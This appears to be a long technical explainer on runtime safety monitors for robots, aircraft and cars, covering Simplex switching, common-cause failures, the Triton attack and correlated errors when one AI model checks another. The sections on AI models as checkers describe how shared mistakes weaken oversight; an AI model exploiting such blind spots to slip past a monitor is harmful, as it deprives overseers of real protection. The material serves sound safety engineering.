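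Zheng and colleagues suggest combining filtering with switching. The monitor would correct an individual command that goes slightly too far, and hand control to the backup when something more basic has failed, such as an assumption about the sensors. That seems sensible for the warehouse robot. The filter can lower the robot's speed when there is a pallet in the aisle, but it has no reliable distance to work from if the scanner is faulty.

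### Giving control back

Once the backup has stopped the robot, the immediate danger has passed and the monitor's test will accept a slow command again. An "unlatched" design then immediately returns control to the routine controller, which may accelerate towards the same pallet. The backup brakes again, and the cycle repeats, perhaps several times a second.

Rapid switching between controllers, which engineers call chatter, wears out motors and brakes, can interrupt other equipment on board, and is unpleasant for passengers. It can also make a machine unstable even if each controller would be stable by itself, because each switch can add a disturbance before the previous one has died away.

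The simplest fix is to have the backup give control back only when conditions are well on the safe side of the threshold for taking it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way. The warehouse robot's backup might take over when there is less than 0.95 m of clear floor at full speed, and give control back only when there is at least 1.5 m.

A "latched" design keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground ahead. Other systems wait for a person to find out what went wrong and reset them. The right condition depends on why the monitor intervened. A robot that stopped for a passing worker can restart by itself, but one that stopped because of a faulty scanner should wait for a technician.

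A backup also has to finish its work within a reasonable time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) builds a recovery deadline into backup controllers for machines whose behaviour can be approximated with linear equations. The design also makes the region from which the backups can recover as large as possible. It saves computing power by using several backups that run at different rates, but it permits only switches between them that are mathematically shown to be stable.

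### Checking the plan instead of the backup

Simplex normally requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe. For machines with simple linear behaviour, standard methods produce both the backup and the switching rule. Most other machines have no standard method, and some of the best available backups are neural networks or optimisation programs that nobody can fully verify.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the proof by checking each backup plan while the machine is running. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machines.) In the warehouse, each pass would go as follows:

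1. The routine controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller writes a complete plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition the robot can safely keep up. An example is "drive at 1.0 metre per second for a tenth of a second, then brake to a halt and stay there".
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe from beginning to end, and afterwards, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
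4. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor crosses it off.

The safety proof is short. The robot begins with a safe plan, such as standing still. After it carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it. The robot therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers produce nonsense. A bad backup makes the robot interrupt its work more often but doesn't make it dangerous. The proof depends on a correct monitor and an accurate model of the machine. Mehmood and colleagues accept the need for an accurate model because conventional proofs also require one.

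In one simulated test of the method, 12 robots started on a circle and each had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

A harder test sent 15 simulated F-16s towards the centre of a circle 90,000 feet across. The backup used neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system, which its developers had analysed mostly with two aircraft. When the networks were used alone, two aircraft collided. With the plan check, the closest pair stayed 1,500.5 feet apart, just above the 1,500-foot minimum, and the aircraft circled in a roundabout pattern that nobody had programmed.

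The plan check can also be less intrusive. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The plan check let them pass 1,600 feet apart, so they made smaller detours.

A six-inch margin is reassuring only if the aircraft fly exactly as the model predicts, although the 1,500-foot limit was already three times the threshold for a near mid-air collision. Computing time could be a bigger obstacle. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. If the same laptop simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about the next seven seconds of flight in each two-second control period. A working system would probably need faster computers or several running in parallel.

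### When several backups disagree

An aircraft may need one backup to avoid other aircraft, another to avoid the ground and another to keep out of no-fly zones. These backups can conflict even when each works perfectly, for example if the best way to avoid another aircraft is to dive towards a hillside.

ASTM International's standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, F3269, includes a design with several backups side by side. According to Hobbs and colleagues, F3269 was the first ASTM standard on run-time assurance. The original version followed the Simplex pattern, and a second version allowed for filters.

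The standard's diagram does not specify which backup takes priority. One option is a single system that considers all the dangers together and, for instance, rejects any manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. This gives better manoeuvres but takes much more time and money. The other option is to keep the backups separate and deal with the most urgent danger first. Engineers can verify separate parts more easily, but an aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground may cross into a no-fly zone. Someone has to set the priorities beforehand, as the collision at Überlingen showed with human orders.

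### Tests on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested switching from a learned controller to a backup on two machines. In both, the neural network and the safety functions ran on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts. Only the monitor and backup controlled the motors.

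The first machine was a pendulum that balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor combined its angles and speeds into an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup should be able to recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back when it fell below 0.1. In the run Nesti and colleagues show, someone pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The backup then steadied it, and the network resumed control.

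Each pass of the control loop had to finish within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured passes took 3.976. To save time, the monitor tested the pendulum's present state and skipped the prediction. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that stability cannot be guaranteed without the prediction, but they never saw a failure caused by skipping it. Their cautious estimate of the recoverable region probably helped.

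The second machine was a rover in a corridor about 20 metres long with two bends. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor acted as a simple filter, limiting the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1.0. If the rover came closer still, the monitor acted as a latched switch, stopping it until a person acknowledged the stop.

The network normally requested no more than 1 metre per second, so it did not trigger the speed limits. To test them, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's output, as an attacker might. The rover swerved more and repeatedly triggered the limits, but it reached the end without an emergency stop. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover while it was moving at normal speed, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

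These results show that the method works on real hardware, but Nesti and colleagues present single runs and give no failure rate. They also kept the zones at the rover's sides small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. The network and the monitor used the same laser scanner, so a scanner fault could have given both wrong data.

The experiments by Jäger and colleagues are more informative because they include failures. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. A backup can recover from larger errors on some bends than on others, so a single safe region that covers every bend has to be small. Jäger and colleagues instead computed a separate region for each range of curvature in advance, and while the robot drives, the monitor combines only the regions for the bends just ahead. This gives the routine controller more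 freedom. The monitor's decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds in the worst case, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

They first simulated the robot with the equations they had used to compute the regions. In four sets of 1,000 runs, they reversed the routine controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m, even though the monitor looked only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead.

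The real robot did much worse with that setting. Jäger and colleagues injected faults as it drove in circles of different sizes, using two backups separately and together. Adding up their results for each look-ahead time gives:

| Look-ahead | Backup interventions | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
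| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer look-ahead compensated by triggering the backup earlier. But Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, so the proof no longer covers the robot as built. Seventy interventions without a breach are encouraging, although a true failure rate of about 4% per intervention could still produce that result.

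The results also raise doubts about using several backups. In simulation, combining a slower backup that could recover from more states with a faster one let the routine controller stray 0.44 m on average before the monitor stepped in, a gain of 3 to 5 cm over the 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the backups alone. On the real robot, all three breaches at 0.50 seconds happened with the combined backups.

Finally, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run, not counting the start and finish. The look-ahead was 0.60 seconds. A shorter look-ahead had failed three times and a longer one had not failed, but three runs are too few to show whether 0.60 seconds was long enough.

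### Errors that the monitor cannot correct

The real robot's failures came from a wrong model of the machine. The warehouse robot can tolerate a small error of this kind but not a large one. At 1.04 metres per second with 0.80 m of clear floor, it should stop 20 cm from the pallet if it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. If a heavy load reduces its braking to 1.2, it stops 9 cm away, so the margin was large enough to cover the error. If its braking falls to 0.8, it hits the pallet at nearly half a metre per second, although the monitor approved the command.

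Engineers can allow for this as Or's test allows for scanner error, by requiring the command to be safe for the weakest brakes and the worst disturbance in a stated range. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots with uncertain positions or movements, and the extra calculation took about 2 milliseconds. But the guarantee fails if the real value lies outside the range.

A wrong picture of the surroundings is harder to allow for. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the system's description of the scene. Every later calculation may be formally correct, but it applies to a street without that pedestrian. A 15 cm allowance for distance errors does not help, because the system has no estimate of the distance to that pedestrian.

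Other rules are difficult to write as limits on position or speed. Zheng and colleagues point out that "maintain a safe distance" has an exact meaning only once someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the kind of operation. A distance that is safe near a wall may be too short near a child who might run. Some conditions also depend on facts that no sensor can observe, or on what will happen later.

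Designers can handle some of these rules by adding yes-or-no conditions alongside the safe set. For example, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, even if it calculates that one is needed. The warehouse robot can check whether the floor supervisor has approved a trip through a pedestrian zone, but it cannot calculate whether the approval was wise.

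## Making the check independent and measuring its reliability

The rover that Nesti and colleagues tested had a neural network to drive it and a monitor to stop it, but both used the same laser scanner. If the scanner had reported clear floor where a box stood, the network would have driven on and the monitor would not have stopped it. Common-cause failures like this limit how much safety a monitor can add. To find that limit, a designer has to identify what the controller and monitor share and measure how often the monitor fails when it should intervene.

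### What a controller and its monitor can share

For the warehouse robot, the list might look like this:

| Shared item | How one fault can defeat both parts | One way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dust on the scanner hides a pallet from both | Give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of another type |
| Power | A blown fuse shuts down the monitor and the brake command | Fit a separate supply, and brakes that close when power fails |
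| Software | A bug in a common operating system freezes both programs | Run different code on different processors |
| Training data | Neither model has seen a person lying on the floor | Use a monitor that only measures distance |
| Assumptions | Both calculate with the brakes of an unloaded robot | Measure the braking of a loaded robot |
| Staff | One technician makes the same mistake in calibrating both sensors | Have different people calibrate them |
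| Network | One overloaded link delays both the speed command and the stop command | Wire the stop circuit directly to the brakes |

Separate devices don't help much if they run the same program. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, describes the concern that a single software fault in digital safety equipment could disable several systems that use identical components.

A shared network can lose a message or deliver one that looks valid but contains wrong information, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats these two failures separately. A lost message is easier to deal with, because the monitor can stop the robot when an expected message fails to arrive. The monitor gets no such warning if an old map arrives with a new time stamp.

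### Why a small overlap matters

Suppose a plant has two shutdown channels, each a complete chain from sensor to valve. Each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the danger is real and the channel has to act. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The shared cause occurs on 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 50 in a million. The remaining failures coincide by chance on (0.95 × 0.001)² of demands, or about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times the first answer.

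| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

When the common share is 5%, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. A third channel with the same weakness would almost eliminate the 0.9 but leave the 50 unchanged. Reducing the common share from 5% to 1% would cut the total by nearly four-fifths, so the money is probably better spent on a different type of sensor than on another of the same type.

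The calculation also applies when the second channel is a person. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may lower HSE's figure for operator failure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, but no lower. Adding an operator who fails 1 time in 10 could reduce the chance of failure from the trip's 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but only if the operator's alarm has its own sensor. If the alarm and the trip use the same faulty thermometer, the operator never learns there is a problem.

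### Separation rules for nuclear and process plants

Criterion 24 of the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* allows the control and protection systems to share some parts, provided that if a shared part fails or is out of service, what remains still meets every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for the protection system. Designers must also limit the connections between the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

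A reactor might have three temperature sensors and shut down when any two of them read too high. Suppose the control system also uses one of these sensors. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system may raise the power, and the same fault leaves the protection system with only two working sensors. They can still shut the reactor down, but only if both work. Another criterion requires the protection system to survive any single failure, which the remaining two sensors cannot do, so this design does not comply. A fourth sensor would solve the problem, because two would still work if the shared sensor and one other failed.

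The criteria also count several failures with one cause as a single failure, so a designer can't dismiss the loss of three sensors in one flood as three unlikely events. As of August 2026, however, the criteria's introduction listed systematic, simultaneous failures of redundant parts among the matters for which the NRC had yet to define suitable requirements.

The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997) adds a more direct test for computer-based protection. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant asks what would happen if a common failure also disabled the safety computers. If a safety function would be lost, the plant needs a different way to perform it or to achieve the same protection. A non-safety system may be used if its quality is good enough. The main control room also needs displays and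 manual controls that do not depend on the safety computers. A separate rule requires some reactor types to have a second emergency shutdown system, different from the first all the way from the sensor output to the point where it cuts power to the control rods. Because the requirement starts at the sensor output, the two systems may still share sensors.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, leaves more to judgement. Unless a plant qualifies its ordinary control system to the same standard, that system must be separate enough from the safety system that it cannot compromise the safety functions. If the failure of one device could both create the danger and disable the protection, designers may share that device between the two systems only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

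Manufacturers still have reasons to combine control and safety systems. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* lists easier simulation, common spare parts and less training. It also lists the risks, which are common-cause failures and the chance that someone programming the control system will accidentally change a safety function. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, describes a combined design in which control and safety programs are logically separate but run in the same controller, and engineers probably change both from one workstation. It warns that this makes independence harder to demonstrate. The rover's chip uses the same arrangement on a smaller scale, with a hypervisor between the neural network and the safety functions.

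### Triton

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's safety controllers were separate from its ordinary control system, and each had three processors that ran the same program and compared results. Engineers loaded that program from a workstation, which the intruders reached through the plant's networks. Each controller also had a key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left switches in the position that allowed it. The intruders then installed their own software, later named Triton, on the controllers.

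In August some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their processors and shut down part of the plant. Investigators then found the malware, which they had not found after a shutdown in June. Nobody was hurt, and the intruders' final aim remains uncertain. An attacker who controls a plant's safety controllers can stop them from acting and then wait for a dangerous fault, or cause one through the ordinary control system.

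The plant's three processors protected it against a random fault in any one of them, but all three accepted their program from the same workstation, so the plant was less separated than it would have looked on a diagram. A network intruder could not turn the physical key switch, but leaving it in the wrong position removed that protection. A warehouse robot would have the equivalent weakness if one update server could change both its learned controller and its monitor. It would be safer to require someone to stand at the robot and turn a key before the monitor's software can change, and to raise an alarm whenever the key is in the position that allows changes.

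### Separately written programs make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to avoid common software faults by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the results. The method, called N-version programming, works well if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

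Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program passed 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

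Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

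Some of these mistakes came from the geometry of the problem. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They cautioned that other problems might give different results, and said that N-version programming could still be useful. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

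A little algebra explains how programs with no common parts can fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to a system that produces errors and another that checks for them. Let b be the chance that the controller proposes something dangerous in a given situation, and t the chance that the monitor misses it there. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is:

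P(error and miss) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both the controller and the monitor. Suppose that 1% of a robot's situations involve glare from a wet floor. The controller makes a dangerous proposal in 10% of those situations, the monitor misses 10% of those proposals, and neither makes mistakes elsewhere. Each then has an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the averages gives one in a million. The actual rate at which both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

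The covariance can also be negative, in which case the pair does better than independent parts would. For example, a laser scanner may miss glass that an ultrasonic sensor detects, but detect a curtain that the ultrasonic sensor misses. It therefore makes sense to choose a monitor for its performance in the controller's worst situations, even if its average score is lower.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

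In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification, 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

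Changing the supplier of the coding tool made little difference. Among pairs of failing programs from the same tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different tools. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

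Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three with a majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, which means much of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting did not correct the shared geometric mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

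Models that answer questions also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

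Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the formula is:

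effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The test used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be defensible.

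Most of these tests used older models, but there is little reason to expect better ones to be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

### Using one model to check another

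A checker that shares a model's mistaken belief will approve the mistake. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judging model consistently overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated a stronger model because it marked correct answers wrong.

A designer should therefore measure how often the checker misses the controller's own mistakes, rather than multiply the two models' error rates to estimate how often both will fail. Approval from a second model is also weaker evidence than it seems, although an objection can be a good reason to slow down or ask a person. If the second model can only make the robot do less, its mistakes waste time but do not remove any other protection.

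Choosing another type of model may not make the check independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and the two kinds of judge made many of the same errors. Ghanem expects more from checks that work differently, such as fixed rules or mathematical proofs, for the kinds of fault they cover. A stopping-distance formula shares no training data with the learned controller, so it cannot pick up errors from that data, but it can still be wrong if someone specified the wrong braking rate.

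These studies measured answers, forecasts and programs, not robots approaching pallets, so their percentages can't replace the 5% in the shutdown example. They do suggest that treating two learned models as independent requires more evidence than the fact that different companies made them.

### A safety channel that uses the learned one

The drawback of complete separation is that the monitor can't use information the learned controller already has. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of that information for a driverless car.

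The work builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a learned system drives the car while a separate safety layer checks laser scanner data for obstacles. The safety layer uses geometry rather than learning and is guaranteed to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. It has no information about where the lanes are, so it may also stop for something harmless beside the car's path.

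Synergistic Simplex lets information pass in both directions:

- From the learned system, the safety layer receives the positions of the lanes. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.
- From the safety layer, the learned system receives the positions of obstacles it has missed. It gets one chance to propose a new path, and the safety layer brakes if the new path also fails the check.

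Bansal and colleagues tested lane sharing in a driving simulator. They recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car behaved as if it had not seen the obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while both safety designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped in time in all ten. With the obstacle near the lane, Perception Simplex completed one of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex completed seven.

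No car hit the near-lane obstacle, even with the learned system alone, because the obstacle was not in the car's path. The second test therefore shows fewer unnecessary stops, not greater safety. The driving model could not accept corrections, so Bansal and colleagues tested sending corrections in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Sending obstacle positions to the learned system reduces the check's independence only slightly, because the safety layer still checks the result. Using learned lane positions in the safety layer reduces it more. Perception Simplex assumes that the safety layer is free of faults, an assumption that Bansal and colleagues had to drop. If lane detection wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the safety layer may only release the throttle when it should brake.

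They give formulas for the case in which the learned system gets both lanes and obstacles wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error makes the car unsafe directly, f₂ the chance that the obstacle error does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe result is:

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
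- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is true only if f₃ is small or the two errors rarely occur together.

The proof treats lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, but this does not show that joint errors are rare. In the test car, both came from one neural network with the same cameras and scanner, so low sun could affect both. The experiments assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection, and no lane errors were injected. The design looks useful where needless stops are a serious problem, but its users should first measure how often the two detectors fail together.

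### Testing a monitor

A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none, and testers need to count these two kinds of failure separately. Waiting for real dangers takes too long. If a warehouse monitor faces one real danger a week, it would take nearly 58 years to face 3,000.

Engineers test the monitor with fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. They might cover the scanner, delay its messages, reverse the steering or replay commands recorded when the aisle was empty. For each fault, they record whether the monitor intervened, whether it did so in time, and whether the backup then kept the machine safe. They also run the machine normally for long periods to count unneeded interventions.

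Even a low rate of false alarms can cause many stops. A monitor that checks ten commands a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly rejects one safe command in 10,000, it will intervene about 29 times a shift. Raising the threshold for intervention would reduce that number but might cause the monitor to miss more dangers, so readers need the rates of both false alarms and missed dangers to judge it.

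Injected faults can also be too easy to detect. Ghanem suggests comparing the checker's miss rate on the controller's own errors with its miss rate on errors planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence. If the checker misses 12% of the controller's errors but only 2% of planted ones, the ratio is 6, and a test that used only planted errors would understate the miss rate on the controller's errors by that factor. For a learned controller, engineers should therefore collect its real mistakes from simulation and trials and include them among the injected faults.

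### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a monitor misses one danger in 1,000. The chance that it handles 3,000 independent demands without a miss is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. If its true failure rate were higher, a clean result would be even less likely. So 3,000 demands without a failure support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Other targets follow the same pattern:

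| Failure rate to rule out | Demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, to support a given failure rate, the monitor must handle three divided by that rate demands without a failure. If it fails once during the test, it needs about 4,700 demands in total to support a rate of 1 in 1,000. If engineers correct the fault, they have a new monitor and should start counting again.

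The rule helps in judging small experiments. Ten runs without a collision, as in the test with an obstacle in the lane, could still come from a system that fails one time in four. Passing the 200 acceptance tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment could only support the claim that a program's failure rate was below about 1.5%, and the worst program's true rate turned out to be 1%.

Testing two channels together soon becomes impractical. Testing each channel 3,000 times supports a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each but gives almost no information about how often they fail together. Supporting a joint failure rate of one in a million would take three million demands on the complete pair. Butler and Finelli make this point about software that must hardly ever fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Experiments cannot justify the assumption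 that separate versions fail independently at such low rates, and Butler and Finelli do not find the other arguments strong enough to justify it either. Designers therefore have to rely partly on evidence about the design itself, such as separate sensors, simple code and proofs.

### Why field conditions can void the result

The figure of 1 in 1,000 applies only to demands like those in the test. Suppose a monitor misses 1 danger in 10,000 in clean air but 1 in 10 when there is dust on the scanner. It would probably pass 3,000 tests in clean air. If 2% of real demands occur in dust, its failure rate in the warehouse is about 1 in 480, roughly twice the 1 in 1,000 suggested by the test.

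Repeated tests can also be misleading. If engineers run 30 simulated scenes 100 times each, and the simulation gives the same answer every time, they have tested 30 demands, not 3,000. That supports a failure rate below 1 in 10. Even millions of normal passes through the control loop don't count as demands, because the monitor had no danger to catch.

The machine also changes after the test, as brakes wear, technicians replace scanners and the site gets a new floor. Retraining the controller may change the mistakes it makes, including some that the monitor is worse at catching, even if the monitor's code stays the same. Any time the monitor spends bypassed also lowers its reliability. The measured reliability doesn't apply at all when there are intruders, because they can look for the one situation that the monitor handles badly and repeat it.

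Operators can catch some of these changes by testing the monitor regularly in service. The NRC's criteria require protection systems to be testable while the reactor is running, one channel at a time, so that staff can find a failed channel before they need it in an emergency. Warehouse staff could similarly place a test obstacle in front of each robot at the start of a shift. They should also record every real intervention and near miss, including the conditions, and use those records to decide which demands to include in the next round of tests.

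## Choosing a safe fallback when stopping can cause harm

A monitor that detects every danger in time can still increase the harm if it triggers the wrong response. Stopping the warehouse robot protects a worker in its path, but during a fire it could trap people behind the robot. A designer therefore needs several fallbacks and a way to choose among them in each situation.

### Three ways to stop a machine

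IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the motors' power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a guide from a maker of robot arms, gives the three definitions:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

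Cutting the power at once does not always give the shortest stop. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second and can brake only with its motors. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring it to rest in the usual 0.45 m. In a category 0 stop, it rolls freely, and if friction slows it at only 0.2 metres per second squared, it travels 3.6 m. Brakes that close when the power fails would shorten that distance, although a sudden stop might throw the load off.

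Category 0 suits a machine that is stable without power. It is also the right choice when the motors or their controls have failed, because a category 1 stop relies on them. Category 1 suits most moving machines whose motors still work. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from a manual for industrial robots, makes category 1 the default. The motors stop the robot, and the controller cuts their power after about a second.

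Category 2 suits a pause in which the machine has to hold its position or resume quickly. The motors stay powered, so a faulty command could still start them moving. This is presumably why *Stop Category*, a glossary from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out Category 2 for shutdowns in dangerous situations. Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, says the choice should be based on the risk assessment and on what the machine needs to function.

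### Robots that fall when they lose power

A walking robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Suppose a robot 1.6 m tall loses power while leaning 2 degrees, and its joints lock. If it topples like a uniform pole, it hits the floor after about 1.5 seconds, with its head moving at nearly 7 metres per second. It could hit anyone within 1.6 m. If the joints do not lock, the legs fold and the robot may fall sooner.

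For this robot, a category 0 stop creates a new hazard, as does a category 1 stop that cuts the power while the robot is still standing. A category 2 stop keeps it upright, but wenglor rules that category out in an emergency, and it depends on balance software that may itself have failed. One compromise is a category 1 stop with a longer first stage, in which the robot kneels before the power goes off. This requires clear floor and a few more seconds of working balance.

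Standards do not yet settle what a safe fallback is for robots that need active control to stay balanced. The proposal for an ISO standard on these robots, which the British trade association MTA circulated, said that no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. Work on one began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. In June 2026 ISO listed the text, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, which is still some way from publication. The draft covers industrial robots of this kind that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but not robots in homes and other non-industrial places. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European adoption project that began in March 2026.

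A guide by AI Plus Info lists 2025 revisions of both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO is writing a separate standard for balancing robots, which suggests that the revision does not settle how they should stop. A parallel ISO draft for industrial mobile robots explicitly excludes balancing robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found research on handling falls and hardware failures, but it also found that standards lagged behind the technology. For now, makers of walking robots have to justify their choice of stop largely from their own risk assessments.

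### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A car that stops in the road may be hit from behind. It may also block traffic, as robotaxis did when they halted during a San Francisco blackout. Designers therefore often prefer to have the car pull over.

Cruise (2024), a regulatory filing by General Motors' driverless-taxi company, includes a ranked list of "degraded states". Each one pairs a fault with a fallback:

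| State | Condition of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless fault, full driving ability | Finish the shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under tighter limits, then return to base |
| DS3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road and park |
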